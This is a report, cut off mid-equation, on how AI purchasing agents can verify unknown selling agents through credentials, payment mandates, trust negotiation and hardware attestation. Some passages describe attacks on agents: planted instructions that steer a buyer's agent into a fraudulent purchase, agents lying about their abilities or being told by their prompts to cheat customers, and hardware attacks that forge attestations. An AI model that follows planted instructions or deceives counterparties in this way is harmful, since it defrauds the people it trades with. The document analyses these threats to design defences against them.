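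Unlike a refundable deposit, a fee also does nothing to keep a seller honest after it has paid, because the money is gone whether or not the seller delivers. Future profits can keep it honest. Rasmusen's *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (1989) summarises a model by Klein and Leffler in which buyers pay more than the cost of production, and sellers maintain quality to keep earning the difference. The honest seller in the example has $6,000 of these profits ahead of it at the start, but only $200 before its last sale.

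### What language models made cheap

Writing a careful job application used to be a signal of the kind Spence described. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a large freelance marketplace, and measured how closely each one was tailored to the job. Before language models were widely used, an application one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as bidding $26 less, on jobs where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Tailoring also predicted whether the worker would complete the job.

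Afterwards, employers' willingness to pay for tailored proposals fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the work got done. Galdin and Silbert then used the earlier data to simulate a market in which written proposals carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Total value fell by only about 1%, partly because less able workers tended to have lower costs.

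*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) uses data from the same site, which in April 2023 gave some workers a tool that wrote a tailored cover letter in one click. The correlation between tailoring and hearing back from an employer fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, because employers couldn't tell which were which, so workers who still took the time to tailor their own letters lost much of the benefit.

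Employers turned to the site's reputation score, and the correlation between a worker's score and hearing back from an employer rose by 22%. The score may be a poor substitute, since Galdin and Silbert estimate that the characteristics employers could observe, including reputation, explained only about 3% of the variation in workers' ability. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, completed jobs or wages, but they studied only the first five months.

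Both studies are about human freelancers, but an AI seller's situation is more extreme because a model can write everything the seller sends. Websites and portfolios have lost value for the same reason. A professional website once took days of work or cost a few hundred dollars, and a cheat can now produce one in minutes. A portfolio can consist of made-up projects, with charts and quotations from invented customers, so it is useful only if the buyer can confirm the projects with someone else.

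A seller's irrevocable spending and years of trading under one name are as hard to fake as before, although a cheat may be able to buy an old name.

### When silence is bad news

When a claim comes with proof, a seller can withhold the facts but can't lie about them. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses the example of a sealed box that can hold up to 100 apples. If the seller says it contains at least six, the buyer should conclude that it contains exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said at least seven. If the seller says nothing, the buyer should assume the box is empty.

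Suppose five sellers have datasets that are 99%, 95%, 90%, 80% and 60% accurate, and each can prove its figure for free. If all stay silent, buyers expect the average, 84.8%, so the three best sellers do better by proving their figures. Buyers then expect 70% from the remaining two, so the seller at 80% also proves its figure. Only the worst seller stays silent, and buyers can infer from its silence that it is the worst. Economists call this process unraveling. It starts with the best sellers, who are the first to leave in Akerlof's market.

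*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reached the same result for a salesman who can conceal facts but not misreport them. The buyer does best to be extremely sceptical, and the salesman then does best to reveal everything. A buyer's agent that was this sceptical would treat a missing test result as a bad one.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most of the theory into two approaches. In one, senders can withhold facts but not lie, while the other starts from Sobel and Crawford's cheap talk, in which senders can lie without penalty. Many real claims fall between the two. For example, a seller backed by a known company can lie about its data but risks a lawsuit.

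A guarantee can sometimes replace proof. Grossman considers products whose quality is too expensive to verify but whose failures are easy to see. Suppose a seller promises to refund the $1,000 if the file fails an agreed test. An honest seller whose cleaning works 90% of the time expects to pay back $100 per sale on average, while a cheat would pay back all $1,000. Grossman argues that buyers should be suspicious of a seller that offers less than a full guarantee. But a cheat that plans to disappear can promise anything, so the guarantee is informative only if the buyer can collect the refund.

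### When silence means little

Unraveling depends on cheap proof. Suppose buyers pay $10 more for each percentage point of accuracy, and a proof costs $120. If buyers expect 70% accuracy from silent sellers, a seller with 80% accuracy would gain only $100 by proving it, so it stays silent. A buyer that assumed the worst of silent sellers would wrongly estimate its accuracy at 60%. If a full report is too expensive, a rough label may be enough. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI systems of uncertain quality, argues that even a simple badge can reduce harmful choices if it reliably flags the bad systems.

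The buyer also has to know that the seller has something to show. In the earlier credential example, failing to produce the credential cut the probability of honesty from 0.50 to 0.11, because most honest sellers held it. If the issuer is new, and only 30% of honest sellers and 5% of cheats hold its credential, producing it still has a likelihood ratio of 6. But failing to produce it lowers the probability only to 0.42, because most honest sellers don't have it either. Milgrom's main result assumes that the buyer can detect when the salesman is withholding information, which is rarely possible with a stranger.

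Sellers can also have good reasons to withhold information. Naming past customers may break a contract, and publishing an agent's instructions may help attackers. Buyers have reasons too, because if an agent revealed that the data were worth $1,250 to its company, the seller could charge $1,249. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Information Asymmetries and Transparency* calls for research on ways for agents to reveal and verify private information conditionally, because strategic concerns can otherwise prevent cooperation that would benefit both sides. Without such methods, each agent may wait for the other to reveal something first.

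In Grossman's example, the seller knows how many apples are in the box. But a seller's agent that has never tested its cleaning program has no result to hide, so the buyer can infer from its silence only that nobody ran the test. If the test is easy to run, the buyer may reasonably wonder why nobody did.

Finally, the buyer has to be able to take in all the evidence. Milgrom analysed a buyer that can absorb only a few facts. The seller shows the most favourable ones, so the buyer should assume that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. If a seller shows three test results out of ten, the other seven are probably no better than the worst of those three. An AI buyer can easily read all ten, so it has less reason than a busy human to accept a selection.

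### A model of pricing agents and buying agents

*When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) applies several of these ideas to a market where both sides use AI agents. Each principal gives its agent a rule that the agent can't break. The two agents then form separate estimates of what the product is worth to the buyer. The paper is theoretical and includes a design for an experiment but no data.

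Xie first shows that a deal can fail even when both sides have the same idea of a fair split. Suppose the seller's rule is to leave the buyer at least 20% of the data's value, and the buyer's rule is to insist on 20%. The seller's agent estimates the value at $1,400 and asks for $1,120. The buyer's agent estimates it at $1,250 and will pay at most $1,000. Proving that the seller followed its rule wouldn't close the gap, because the agents disagree about what the data is worth.

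Xie therefore separates two things a seller might prove. Evidence about its estimate, such as the data behind the $1,400 figure, could persuade the buyer that a higher price is justified. An attested pricing rule, meaning signed evidence that the agent followed the rule its principal set, could show that the seller isn't just charging as much as it thinks the buyer will pay. Neither kind of evidence can replace the other, and neither establishes what the data are worth.

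Proof can also change the rules principals choose. In one of Xie's numerical examples, when the seller can't prove restraint, it prices aggressively and the buyer responds with a strict rule. Once the seller can prove restraint, it prices moderately and the buyer relaxes its rule. The seller's payoff rises by 29% before subtracting the cost of the proof. Xie picked the numbers to show that this can happen, so the example isn't evidence of how often it would.

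In the model, binding restraint works much like the entry fee. A seller that expects many future sales gains more from committing itself than one that doesn't, so only the first will make a commitment whose cost lies between the two gains. If the commitment costs less than either gain, both sellers may make it, and it no longer distinguishes them.

Xie makes four predictions about markets run by agents:

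- Persistent, authenticated identities will reduce overcharging when future business is valuable.
- Reputation will influence buyers more when the feedback comes from transactions that they can verify.
- Attested pricing rules will matter most when the seller knows much more than the buyer.
- Sellers will adopt verification first where purchases are frequent and valuable.

The last prediction is discouraging for a buyer that wants one dataset from a stranger, because the seller has little reason to pay for proof it will use only once. Sellers may also provide too little proof because some of the benefit goes to buyers, who have less to check. But they may provide too much if the proof mainly helps them justify higher prices.

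These incentives weaken when identities are cheap to replace. In Xie's model, the future penalty for overcharging can't exceed the value of the seller's reputation or the cost of starting again under a new identity, whichever is lower. If a seller expects $6,000 of future profit but can replace its identity for $5, the penalty is at most $5.

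## How can an agent check who the stranger is and who answers for it?

A seller that can replace its identity for $5 has almost nothing to lose by cheating under the old one. The buyer's agent therefore needs to link the seller's agent to a company or person that can't disappear as easily, and check that this party has agreed to the sale. These checks take seconds with well-established cryptography, but finding an issuer whose signature the buyer's agent can trust is harder.

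### One identity check, step by step

Suppose the seller's agent claims to work for a data company. A business register has signed a credential that ties the company's name to the company's public key, and the company has used its own key to sign a credential for its agent's key. The buyer's agent already has the register's public key, which is its root of trust. It can check the seller like this:

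1. It fetches the seller's profile and checks the signature, which exposes any change that somebody else has made. AG2's *Card Signing*, the documentation of a toolkit for building agents, explains what an attacker could do by altering or replacing a profile: send the buyer's messages to another machine, drop a login requirement or add abilities that the real agent lacks.
2. It sends a fresh random number for the seller's agent to sign. This stops an impostor with copied credentials, and also an attacker who recorded an earlier exchange and has only a signature on an old number to replay.
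3. It checks the register's signature on the company's credential and the company's signature on the agent's credential. It also confirms that the agent's credential contains the key that signed the random number. This stops a fraudster who has invented a company, or who has written a false credential in the name of a real one.
4. It checks that neither credential has expired and that neither issuer has revoked one. This stops an agent that the company has withdrawn, and a thief whose theft the company has reported.
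5. It checks that the same key signed the offer and the payment address. Otherwise, someone who can alter messages could leave everything else intact and substitute another wallet.

A profile usually gives the location of the key for checking its signature. If the buyer's agent accepts whatever key it finds there, a fraudster can easily sign a false profile with a new key and give that key's location. The signature is useful only if the credentials connect the key to the register.

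An impostor can also relay the buyer's random number to the real company's agent. It poses as a customer, presents the number as its own challenge, and returns the signature to the buyer's agent. The company's agent can prevent this by signing the number together with the name of the party it thinks it is dealing with. It would then sign the impostor's name, and the buyer's agent would notice the mismatch.

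### What different systems tie to the key

Several systems can supply the profile, the keys and the credentials, and a valid signature means something different in each.

| System | What a valid signature shows | Root of trust | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web domain certificate | The server controls this web domain | Certificate authorities that browsers accept | Nearly universal |
| Signed Agent Card | The holder of a certain key published this profile | Whichever keys the buyer accepts | Optional, and rare on the open web |
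| Decentralised identifier with credentials | The same party still controls the identifier, and named issuers vouch for certain facts | Whichever issuers the buyer accepts | Mature standards, few trusted issuers |
| Signed web request | The request came from the holder of an operator's key | A list of operators' keys | Some cloud agents use it |
| Verifiable legal entity identifier | A registered organisation gave this person this role | The foundation that runs the system | Available for organisations and staff, proposed for agents |

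The Agent Card is the profile format of the Agent2Agent protocol, or A2A. Two programs may write the same profile with different spacing or order, so the signing software first converts it to a standard form, as the Agentic AI Foundation describes. The card then names its key and where to fetch it. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* notes that signing is optional, and that whoever runs the buyer's agent still has to decide which issuers to accept and what to do when one revokes a key. Lumar's *A2A agent card* (2026) describes the cards as standard inside the agent platforms of Microsoft, Amazon and Google. But in July 2026 Lumar could not verify any publisher of a public card on the open web, where the data purchase takes place.

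Domain certificates are most useful when the buyer already knows the domain. Hood (2026), in *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification*, proposes verifying an agent's affiliation by having the applicant prove that it controls a domain, which it does by placing a specified entry in the domain's public records. Hood puts agents that merely state an affiliation in a lower tier. The specification is an individual's early draft, not an adopted standard, but a buyer could use the distinction today. If a seller claims to belong to a well-known data company, the buyer's agent can ask it to prove control of that company's domain.

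A decentralised identifier is a name that anyone can create from a key pair, without asking a registrar. It leads to a public document listing the owner's current keys, so the owner can change keys and keep the name. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines such identifiers with credentials. In tests on an Ethereum test network, delays stayed within seconds and network fees below a dollar. The paper's security analysis assumes that credential issuers do their job correctly. A cheat can create a thousand identifiers, so the buyer learns little from one until a trustworthy issuer has attached a credential to it.

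Signed web requests help a website recognise visiting agents. Under schemes such as Web Bot Auth, which Reid and colleagues recommend to organisations that deploy agents, an operator's software signs parts of each request. This identifies only agents that declare themselves. Loosemore (2026) notes in *Know Your Agent* that other agents work through the customer's own browser or app, so the website may receive exactly the same cookies and device signals as it would from the customer. A valid login therefore shows that the visitor controls the account, but doesn't show that a human is present.

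Of the five systems, the verifiable legal entity identifier comes closest to identifying whom the buyer could sue. It is a signed version of the legal entity identifier, a standard code for organisations that financial regulators already use to keep track of companies. *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026), from the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), describes how the signed version extends the code. GLEIF runs the system under a committee of public authorities from more than 50 jurisdictions, and it accredits issuers. An issuer signs a credential for a company, and a further credential names a person who holds a role there, such as chief financial officer. GLEIF proposes adding an Agent Mandate Credential, which that officer would sign for an agent.

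Sources disagree about whether agents need their own identities. GLEIF reports that one draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, would give each agent its own identity and credentials, separate from those of users and devices. GLEIF doubts that anyone will soon agree on what a lasting agent identity consists of, because models, tools and sub-agents keep changing. It would rather record who controls an agent and what that party allows it to do, which is the "thin" identity a buyer mainly needs if it wants its $1,000 back.

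### Withdrawn and stolen credentials

A thief who copies the seller's private key passes every part of the identity check until someone revokes the credential. Revocation is one of the weaker parts of decentralised systems. Reid and colleagues explain that an issuer has no reliable way to announce that a credential is no longer valid without a central provider in contact with everyone who might check it. Current systems make credentials expire quickly instead, which is awkward for agents that run for months.

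According to GLEIF's *Expanding vLEI Ecosystem* (2025), automatically checking a key's current state reveals revocation instantly. The vLEI system also uses key pre-rotation, in which the owner commits to the next key in advance, typically by publishing its hash. A thief who has only the current key can't replace it with their own, so the owner can recover the identity.

Instant revocation helps only buyers that check the key when they make a purchase. Agents that make many deals will want to store the result and reuse it. Suppose a thief with a stolen key sells ten worthless files an hour at $1,000 each, and the company then revokes the key. If buyers recheck the key once a day, the thief can take up to another $240,000. If they recheck it every five minutes, the thief can make about one more sale. Neither schedule helps anyone who bought before the company noticed the theft. GLEIF's open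 questions include how old the stored information may be, who should set that limit and who should bear the losses that occur within it.

### Proof that an agent may act for its principal

The seller's agent may belong to a real company that hasn't allowed it to sell anything. A mandate is a signed statement of what a principal allows its agent to do and within what limits. Payment companies have mostly developed mandates for buyers' agents, because a shop that takes an agent's order needs to know that the customer will honor it.

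Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025. The data purchase would work roughly as follows under AP2. The buying company's purchasing manager won't be present when the agent finds a seller, so the manager signs an open mandate in advance. An open mandate records the user's goals and limits before anyone has settled the details, according to the unofficial guide agentpaymentsprotocol.eu (2026). This one lets the agent spend at most $1,000 on cleaned address data and is valid until Friday. It should also name the agent's public key, or anyone who copied the mandate could use it.

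The agent negotiates with the seller. Once they agree on the file and the price, a closed mandate authorises that exact order, and a linked payment mandate authorises the payment for it. The seller checks the manager's signature and confirms that the file, price and date fall within the limits. The payment provider checks the payment mandate before moving the money. AP2's specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, also provides for a receipt for each mandate and describes how the parties can use the mandates as evidence in a dispute.

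If the seller persuades the buyer's agent to raise its offer to $1,050, the order exceeds the mandate and the payment should fail. But if the agent follows planted instructions to buy a worthless file for $1,000, the payment goes through, because the manager allowed a purchase of that size.

A cap can also fail when several sellers check it separately. Suppose the agent accepts $1,000 offers from two sellers at once. Each seller sees a valid signature and a price within the limit, but together they have approved $2,000. GLEIF distinguishes the text of a mandate, which an agent can safely store, from its state, which is how much of the limit is left and whether the principal has cancelled it. A card network checks the available funds at each payment. On open payment systems, no single intermediary keeps track of the mandate, so a total cap offers little protection until someone takes on that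 job.

Mastercard's Verifiable Intent addresses a similar need to AP2. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* quotes Mastercard's Pablo Fourez describing it as a "shared record of user intent" that the whole payments industry can rely on. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol is closer to a signed web request, in which the agent signs its messages to a shop so that the shop can tell an agent that Visa recognises from an unknown bot.

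These schemes are at different stages. GLEIF reports that Visa's protocol has handled agents' purchases in production since December 2025 and that Mastercard's Agent Pay is also in production. Reid and colleagues report that when Agent Pay launched in Australia in January 2026, the shop, its bank and the cardholder's bank could each see that an agent had made the purchase. In early 2026, Mao and colleagues judged AP2 to be a proposal with no widely adopted reference implementation. Nawrocki (2026) reports in *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* that Google gave AP2 in April to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, which replace passwords. The FIDO Alliance says the version released alongside the donation added support for purchases made while the human is absent.

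There was still no common standard in September 2026. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), Andrew Shikiar, chief executive of the FIDO Alliance, wrote that shops and banks still needed a way to verify that an agent acts for an authenticated person, within limits that the person can revoke.

The payments industry often calls this "Know Your Agent", after the rules that require banks to identify their customers. Loosemore argues that an organisation has to check who runs the agent, whose authority it acts on and whether that authority covers the requested action, and then keep a record so that the person it acts for can challenge the result. In Loosemore's view, no single product or badge can do all of this. Loosemore also wants limits on the action itself, such as a spending cap or a fresh confirmation, because many agents will arrive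 with no evidence.

All of this mainly protects the seller. The buyer's agent needs proof of the selling agent's mandate, which GLEIF's proposed credential could provide. In GLEIF's example, a chief financial officer authorises a treasury agent to exchange currencies up to a set limit and for a set period. The agent sends its instruction with the credentials for the company, the officer and the mandate, and the payment provider checks all three before acting. A sales director could similarly sign a statement that an agent may sell a named dataset for at least $900 until March. The buyer would then know that the company had approved the sale, but only the data's original owner could confirm that the company had the right to resell it.

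These checks are harder when an agent delegates work. If the seller's agent starts a second agent to handle the delivery, the buyer should check that the second agent's permissions are no wider than the first's. IETF's *A2A Trust* (2026), another individual draft, notes that no current standard defines how to do this. GLEIF has not decided whether agents that hold its credential should be able to delegate further.

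### What answerability is worth

Lawyers seem more worried about gaps in the evidence than about gaps in the law. Chris Reed, one of the writers GLEIF reviews, argues that ordinary contract rules should usually settle what authority a user gave an agent. Others expect courts to look first at the agent's terms of service, which vendors will tend to write to make users responsible. But in many jurisdictions a machine can't act as a legal agent, so a responsible human has to remain in the chain. A mandate signed in advance may satisfy that requirement, though GLEIF admits it can't predict how a court would treat one.

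A dispute may also involve several parties. Thomas Hardjono of MIT, who took part in GLEIF's workshop, counted five in a typical payment by an agent: the consumer, the AI provider, the cloud provider, the company that connects the agent to the payment system, and the bank. Their obligations are unclear by default when software starts the payment.

Even a clear legal claim may be worth little on a $1,000 purchase. Suppose a cheated buyer knows whom to sue and has a 40% chance of getting its $1,000 back, but suing costs $200. Its expected loss from being cheated falls from $1,000 to $800, and the minimum probability that the seller is honest that it should require before buying falls from 0.80 to 0.76. If suing costs $400 or more, the claim isn't worth pursuing and the threshold stays at 0.80.

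Knowing the company behind an agent may still make honesty more likely, since a company with premises and regular customers has more to lose. But a cheat can replace a company as well as an agent. If a new company with new credentials costs $300 to set up, and a cheat earns $600 more from selling a worthless file than from an honest sale, it can abandon its company after every fraud and still come out ahead.

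### Revealing credentials in stages

The buyer's agent may have sensitive information too. The seller might want proof that the buyer can pay, but the buyer might not want to show its bank details to an unknown company. If each refuses to show anything until it has seen the other's credentials, the exchange can't start.

Winsborough, Seamons and Jones worked on this problem in *Automated Trust Negotiation*, long before language models. In their design, each credential has a disclosure rule stating what the other side must show first. Some credentials can be shown to anyone, and showing those unlocks others. In one example, Acme Widget, a small manufacturer, wants A1 Shipping to carry cargo from Hong Kong to Vancouver. The shipper wants evidence of Acme's reputation, its credit, its warehouse in Hong Kong and its delivery contract in Vancouver. Acme will show evidence of its credit only to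 a reputable business, its warehouse lease only to a shipper, and its contract only to a business that is both. The shipper will show its customer references only to a reputable business.

The exchange goes as follows:

1. Acme's agent asks for the service. The shipper's agent replies with its membership of a trade association, which rates it "good". It shows this to anyone.
2. That rating unlocks Acme's proof of $15,000 in credit. Acme's agent sends it, along with a membership credential that rates Acme "excellent".
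3. Acme's rating unlocks the shipper's two references, from manufacturers that Acme already trusts to recognise a shipper.
4. The references unlock Acme's lease and contract. Acme's agent sends them, and the shipper's agent accepts the job.

Winsborough and colleagues call this the eager strategy, because each agent sends whatever it can as soon as the rules allow. Its weakness is that Acme reveals its credit in the second message, before it has any proof that A1 is a shipper. If the references had been missing, Acme would have revealed its credit for nothing. Under their parsimonious strategy, the agents first exchange requests and send credentials only when they can see a complete route to a deal, so Acme holds back its proof of credit until the last step. But the requests can also reveal information. An agent that asks for proof that the other side is a shipper before it will continue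 hints that it holds something only shippers may see.

Winsborough and colleagues show that both strategies succeed whenever the two sets of rules permit a deal. Sometimes the rules prevent one because each side is waiting for the other. A data seller might show its licence only to buyers that have proved they have funds, while the buyer proves its funds only to sellers that have shown a licence. If they can find a third party they both trust, they could ask it to inspect both documents and report only whether they pass.

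The rules also can't require that a stranger not hold a particular credential. Each side chooses what to show, so a seller with one good reference and one bad one will withhold the bad one. Trust negotiation can establish favorable facts about a stranger, but it won't reveal that a trade association has expelled a seller unless the buyer asks the association directly.

In the original design, a separate program holds the credentials and applies the disclosure rules. This still makes sense for an agent built on a language model, because a stranger might talk the agent into showing its bank details too early. GLEIF describes a modern version from the security company Terminal 3, in which any model can do the planning, but a separate, protected program holds the keys and enforces the limits. The model never sees the keys, so nobody can trick it into revealing them.

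### Proving one fact at a time

In the original design, an agent must show either the whole credential or none of it. A register's credential for the data company might contain its registration number, its annual revenue and a director's home address, even though the buyer needs only the registration number. With selective disclosure, the company can show only that number, and the register's signature remains valid.

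One common method uses hashes. The issuer attaches a long random number to each fact, hashes each pair and signs the list of hashes. The company gives the buyer the signed list, the registration number and its random number. The buyer's agent hashes those two numbers together and looks for the result in the list. Without the random numbers, the buyer could work out a hidden fact, such as a yes-or-no answer, by hashing both possibilities and seeing which hash is in the list.

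IETF's *Agent-SD-JWT* (2026), also a draft, applies this method to A2A profiles. The agent adds its own signature to prove that it holds the matching private key, so a buyer can't use what it received to pose as the seller elsewhere. With the simple method, two buyers who receive the same signed list can compare their copies and see that they dealt with the same seller. The seller can avoid this by getting several credentials and using each one only once.

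Zero-knowledge proofs go further by letting an agent convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The buyer's agent could prove that a bank has signed a statement showing a balance of at least $1,000, and the seller would learn neither the balance nor, with a suitable design, the account holder's name. The buyer's agent should still be careful about how many such questions it answers, because a seller that can keep asking about different amounts can find any whole-dollar balance below $2,048 in eleven questions by halving the range each time. If the credential stated the buyer's budget instead, the seller would learn the most it could charge.

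Privacy also makes an agent harder to hold accountable. If a seller proves only that it is a licensed data company, the buyer has no name to put on a complaint. A third party could hold the seller's name and release it only in a dispute, but the buyer would then depend on that party to keep accurate records and release the name when it should.

### What a correct identity leaves open

An agent can pass every part of an identity check and still be incompetent, dishonest or hijacked. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis of A2A profiles by the security firm Trustwave, which found that a malicious agent could attract most of the tasks other agents assigned by exaggerating its abilities in its profile. It didn't have to break authentication, because it lied only about its skills. To deal with this, Xu and colleagues add a challenge about the agent's current condition, such as its context and workload.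 That is a step toward checking the running software, which needs different kinds of evidence.

Hijacking is harder to notice, because a hijacked agent signs the attacker's payment address with its real key. If the company has published its payment address somewhere the agent can't change, the buyer's agent can compare that address with the signed one. A mandate that lists permitted payment addresses would allow the same check.

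### Who vouches for the issuers?

The buyer's agent accepted the business register's key without proof, and an agent that accepts the wrong root key will accept everything that depends on it. Errors can also build up along a chain of issuers, as they do along a chain of agents, so Winsborough and colleagues suggest that agents limit the length of the chains they accept.

Reid and colleagues believe the main gap is the lack of a widely trusted issuer to make agents' credentials meaningful. They argue that the standards for identifiers and credentials are already mature. They compare the situation with the web before Let's Encrypt, a free, automated certificate authority that helped make encrypted connections nearly universal. Agent platforms can issue credentials to their own agents, but an agent that someone runs on a private server has no comparable issuer. They think a standards body with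 government funding might be best placed to fill the gap, but say none has taken on the job.

The task may be harder than the comparison with Let's Encrypt suggests. A computer can check control of a web domain in seconds and at almost no cost. Confirming that a company exists, and that a particular person is authorized to sign for it, requires checking official records and sometimes asking people. A free, automated issuer could probably assure the buyer that it has reached the same agent as last week, but would be much less able to identify who owes the buyer $1,000.

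GLEIF proposes building on existing organisational identity instead of creating a new system for AI. In a post on GLEIF's blog, *When AI agents transact, who stands behind them?*, Kech (2026) argues that the law on responsibility is sound but that there is no way to prove, at machine speed, which organisation is behind an agent. GLEIF's approach seems the most promising for sales between companies, though GLEIF has an obvious interest in recommending its own system. Nobody has yet defined the exact format of the agent credential, and payment providers lack a standard way to receive and check it. GLEIF describes Agent-Anchor, a tool that ties these credentials to an automated agent, as a prototype and not a deployed product. A small seller may also have no legal entity identifier.

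Card networks and large platforms can act as roots sooner because they already vet their members. But their credentials are of little use outside their own networks, and Shikiar argues that no single company should try to vouch for every agent. Hood suggests that credit bureaus could rate agents as they now rate people and businesses, but the draft leaves each bureau to decide how to score them.

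Until one of these becomes common, a buyer's agent can accept several roots and set a different limit for each. It might risk $1,000 on a seller with a current company credential and a mandate to sell, but $20 on one that has proved only that it controls a web domain. Reid and colleagues recommend an explicit policy of this kind that states which strangers an organisation's agents may deal with, at what stakes and after what checks. If no acceptable issuer vouches for a stranger, they advise treating it as a possible adversary, however cooperative it seems.

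## How can an agent check what model and instructions the stranger runs?

*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out that a seller's agent can hold a valid company credential and still run a compromised model. The agent's operator may also have rewritten its system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before every conversation. To check what is running, the buyer's agent can use evidence from the seller's hardware, a mathematical proof of the computation, or a comparison of the other agent's outputs with those of a known model.

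### Remote attestation, step by step

Some processors can run a program in a protected area of memory, called a trusted execution environment, that even the machine's own operating system can't read or change. Remote attestation lets a distant party check which software the processor loaded there. In the data purchase it would go like this:

1. The seller's processor loads the agent's software into protected memory and computes a hash of it, called the measurement.
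2. The software generates a key pair inside the protected memory, so the private key never leaves it.
3. The buyer's agent sends a fresh random number.
4. The processor puts the measurement, the public key and the random number into a report. It signs the report with an attestation key, which it derives from a secret built into the chip.
5. The buyer's agent checks the signature through a chain of certificates that ends at the chip's manufacturer, its root of trust here. It also checks the random number and looks for the measurement on its list of accepted values.
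6. It then continues only over a connection secured by the public key in the report.

If the buyer's agent skipped the last step, a dishonest agent could forward a genuine report from someone else's uncompromised machine and then answer the messages itself.

Large models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), which need their own reports. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that combines a report from an Intel processor with one from an NVIDIA GPU. The GPU releases the keys for its encrypted connections only after the chain of reports passes verification.

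Passing the check is evidence that genuine hardware launched approved software. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that the strength of this evidence depends on the hardware design, how current the list of accepted values is, and how much the buyer trusts the manufacturer.

### What needs measuring

A measurement made at launch covers only what the processor had loaded by then. An operator could start approved software and then have it load a prompt with instructions to cheat. The approved software therefore has to hash everything it loads later and add those hashes to the report.

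Omega, the system in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025), does this for the agent's code, the model, any LoRAs (small files that adjust a model's behaviour), the agent's policy, the customer's input and the result. It saves time by measuring only what is new since the last report. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) simulates a monitor that checks the model, each tool and a hash of the system prompt against approved versions just before the model runs. The monitor refuses the request if anything differs. These checks happen inside one program and produce no signed report for an outsider. They also don't cover agents that receive the request later, which would matter if the seller's agent hands the cleaning to another agent.

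| Part of the agent | What a cheat could do if nobody measured it | Where the known value could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Run a cheaper or retrained model | The published files, for an open model |
| System prompt | Tell the agent to send worthless files | Somebody who has read the prompt |
| Tools | Replace the cleaning program | The program's published code, unless the tool runs on another company's server |
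| Memory | Keep planted instructions from an earlier conversation | Nowhere, because memory changes with every customer |

The hash of a secret prompt shows only whether the prompt has changed. To learn more, the buyer needs an auditor to sign a statement that it has read the prompt with that hash and found no instruction to deceive customers. The simplest solution for memory is to start each sale with an empty memory, which has a known hash, but then the seller's agent can't use anything it learned from earlier customers, including useful information.

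When an agent is buying data, the most useful measurement may be of the program that cleaned it. If a well-known open-source program cleaned the file inside protected memory, the report can include the hash of the resulting file, and the buyer needs to know much less about the model that negotiated the price.

### When the suspect owns the machine

Companies often use this kind of hardware to hide their data from their cloud provider. A buyer dealing with a stranger has a harder problem, because the seller may own the machine and be able to open its case.

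Researchers published three attacks of this kind in 2025. Each uses an interposer, a small device that sits between a memory module and its slot.

- **WireTap**, disclosed in September, needed less than $1,000 of hardware and 45 minutes to extract a signing key from an Intel processor with DDR4 memory, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. Whoever holds such a key can sign a report about software that never ran. The researchers tried the attack on four blockchain networks and advised networks not to admit arbitrary machines as trusted members.
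- **Battering RAM** makes several memory addresses lead to the same physical location, and uses the overlap to extract secrets.
- **TEE.fail**, disclosed in October, works on newer DDR5 memory and defeats current protections from both Intel and AMD. SecurityWeek reports that it breaks NVIDIA's GPU attestation too, because that relies on the processor's. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, notes that the attacker must also control the operating system's kernel. That is an obstacle for an outsider, but the machine's owner controls the kernel already.

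Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, traces TEE.fail and Battering RAM to the way these processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always encrypts to the same result, so an attacker can recognise repeated values. Fixing this requires new hardware, which Sakurai considers unrealistic to wait for in 2026. Some attacks need only software, not access to the machine's memory slots. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports one that extracts the seed behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan server processors.

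These costs are low enough to matter for a $1,000 sale. The cheat in the earlier example saves $600 by sending a worthless file instead of cleaning one, so two frauds would pay for $1,000 of equipment. An attestation from a machine in the seller's own office therefore does little to rule out a determined cheat, though it still rules out one who lacks the skill or patience for such an attack.

Sakurai's remedy is to check who manages the machine. That organisation signs a certificate for the chip's unique number, and the buyer's agent compares that number with the one in the attestation evidence. If they match, and the organisation is a large cloud provider with guarded buildings, the seller probably hasn't opened the case. The comparison adds about 5 milliseconds. The check works even if a cheating seller has stolen the attestation key from a machine at home, because the manufacturer's certificates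 tie that key to the home machine's number. However, the buyer must trust the cloud provider's guards and records as well as the manufacturer, and a seller that uses its own server can't take part.

### Proofs of inference

Many agents send text to an AI company and act on the reply instead of running a model themselves. Attesting the seller's machine can then show the buyer that approved code sent the request to that company, but not what the company ran. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives the example of a routing service that secretly substitutes a cheaper model.

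A cryptographic proof of inference addresses this without trusted hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment to its model's weights, similar to a hash. With each reply it sends a proof that a model with those weights produced that text from that prompt. Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. Most of a language model's work is multiplying large tables of numbers. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 tables *A* and *B* in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. To check a claimed answer *C*, a verifier can pick a random list *r* of 1,000 numbers and test whether

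*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*.

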